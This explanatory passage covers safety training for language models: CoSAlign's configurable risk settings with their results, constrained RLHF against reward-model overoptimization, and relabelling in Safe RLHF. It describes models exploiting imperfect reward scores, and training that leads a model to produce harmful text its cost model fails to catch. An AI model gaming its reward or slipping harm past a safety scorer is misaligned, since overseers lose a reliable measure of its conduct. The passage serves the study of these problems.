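The training method, CoSAlign, starts with eight categories of risk, such as violence and breaches of privacy. Each category can be allowed or forbidden, which gives 256 combinations. Ten templates turn these into 2,560 written configs. Several models answer each prompt under different configs, and a program scores the answers by their errors. An allowed risk counts as a small error, failing to answer as a medium one, and a forbidden risk as a large one.

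Suppose these errors count as 0.1, 1 and 3, and a user asks for a scene with a sword fight. If the config allows violence, the scene has an error of 0.1 and a refusal has 1, so the model learns to prefer the scene. If the config forbids violence, the scene has an error of 3, so the model learns to prefer the refusal. The training data contain about 122,000 such pairs, which give the model many examples where the right answer to a prompt depends on the config.

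Zhang and colleagues tested CoSAlign on Llama 3.1-8B, including with configs that allowed weapons, drugs or sexual content, three categories left out of training. They compared it with the original model, given the same config and five worked examples. In a third version, the CoSAlign model checked its own answers and replaced those it classified as unsafe with refusals.

| Method | Configs | Helpful and within the config | Helpful but outside it |
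|---|---|---|---|
| Config and five examples | Familiar | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| CoSAlign | Familiar | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| CoSAlign with self-check | Familiar | 45.5% | 3.0% |
| Config and five examples | New | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| CoSAlign | New | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| CoSAlign with self-check | New | 36.6% | 4.0% |

CoSAlign roughly doubled the share of good answers on new configs but also more than doubled the share of forbidden ones. The paper's main score adds points for helpful answers within the config and subtracts points for helpful answers outside it, so it rose from 0.14 to 0.29 on new configs despite the increase in forbidden answers. Like an average cost limit, this score allows extra help for one user to make up for harm to another.

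Human judges rated answers to 200 prompts that specialists had written for five realistic organisations. They found 77% of CoSAlign's answers helpful and within the config, and 8% helpful but outside it. For the best alternative without human filtering, the figures were 64% and 19%. Mistakes were especially common when a prompt asked for one thing the config allowed and another it forbade.

A config can express differences that a single number can't, such as allowing a fight but not a severed limb. But it sets no limit on how often the model may break the rules, and the training doesn't keep that rate below a chosen level. Zhang and colleagues use configs to define harm in each context, while Safe RLHF and its successors start from an existing definition. A designer could combine the two approaches by labelling responses as safe or unsafe under each config and then training with a penalty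 like RePO's.

### Where a reward stops measuring quality

Some limits apply to reward instead of harm. A reward model only approximates what people want, so beyond some point a higher score goes with worse writing. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studies models trained on several rewards at once, each for a different aspect of quality. The method uses constraints to stop each reward from rising past the point where it stops being a good guide to quality. The Lagrange multipliers then set the weights on the rewards, so the designer doesn't have to.

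They found that these points depend on how the rewards are related. Suppose a chatbot has two rewards, a for detail and b for relevance, and the true quality of its answers is

12a + 12b − a² − b² − ab

The last term reflects an overlap between detail and relevance, since a detailed answer tends to score well on both. If a designer tests detail alone, with b = 0, quality peaks at a = 6. Testing relevance alone also gives a peak at 6. But a model trained up to both limits has a quality of only 36, while limits of 4 and 4 would give 48. Each limit was correct for its reward alone, but the best value of each is lower when the two rewards are combined.

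Moskovitz and colleagues therefore also describe a method that searches for the right points during a single training run. The search requires a measure of true quality, which is usually expensive to obtain, and that is why people train reward models.

A limit fixed in advance can thus go out of date even if the prompts and users stay the same. The tolerable amount of harm, however, shouldn't change just because a developer has added a reward for detail. The cost score that corresponds to that amount can change, since training may lead the model to write harmful text that the cost model doesn't recognise. The developer then needs to keep the tolerance fixed and measure the score again. Dai and colleagues collected new labels and trained a new cost model in each of their three rounds. The first model correctly classified 96% of test responses as safe or unsafe. The next two, which also had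 to handle the new hostile prompts, classified about 85% correctly.
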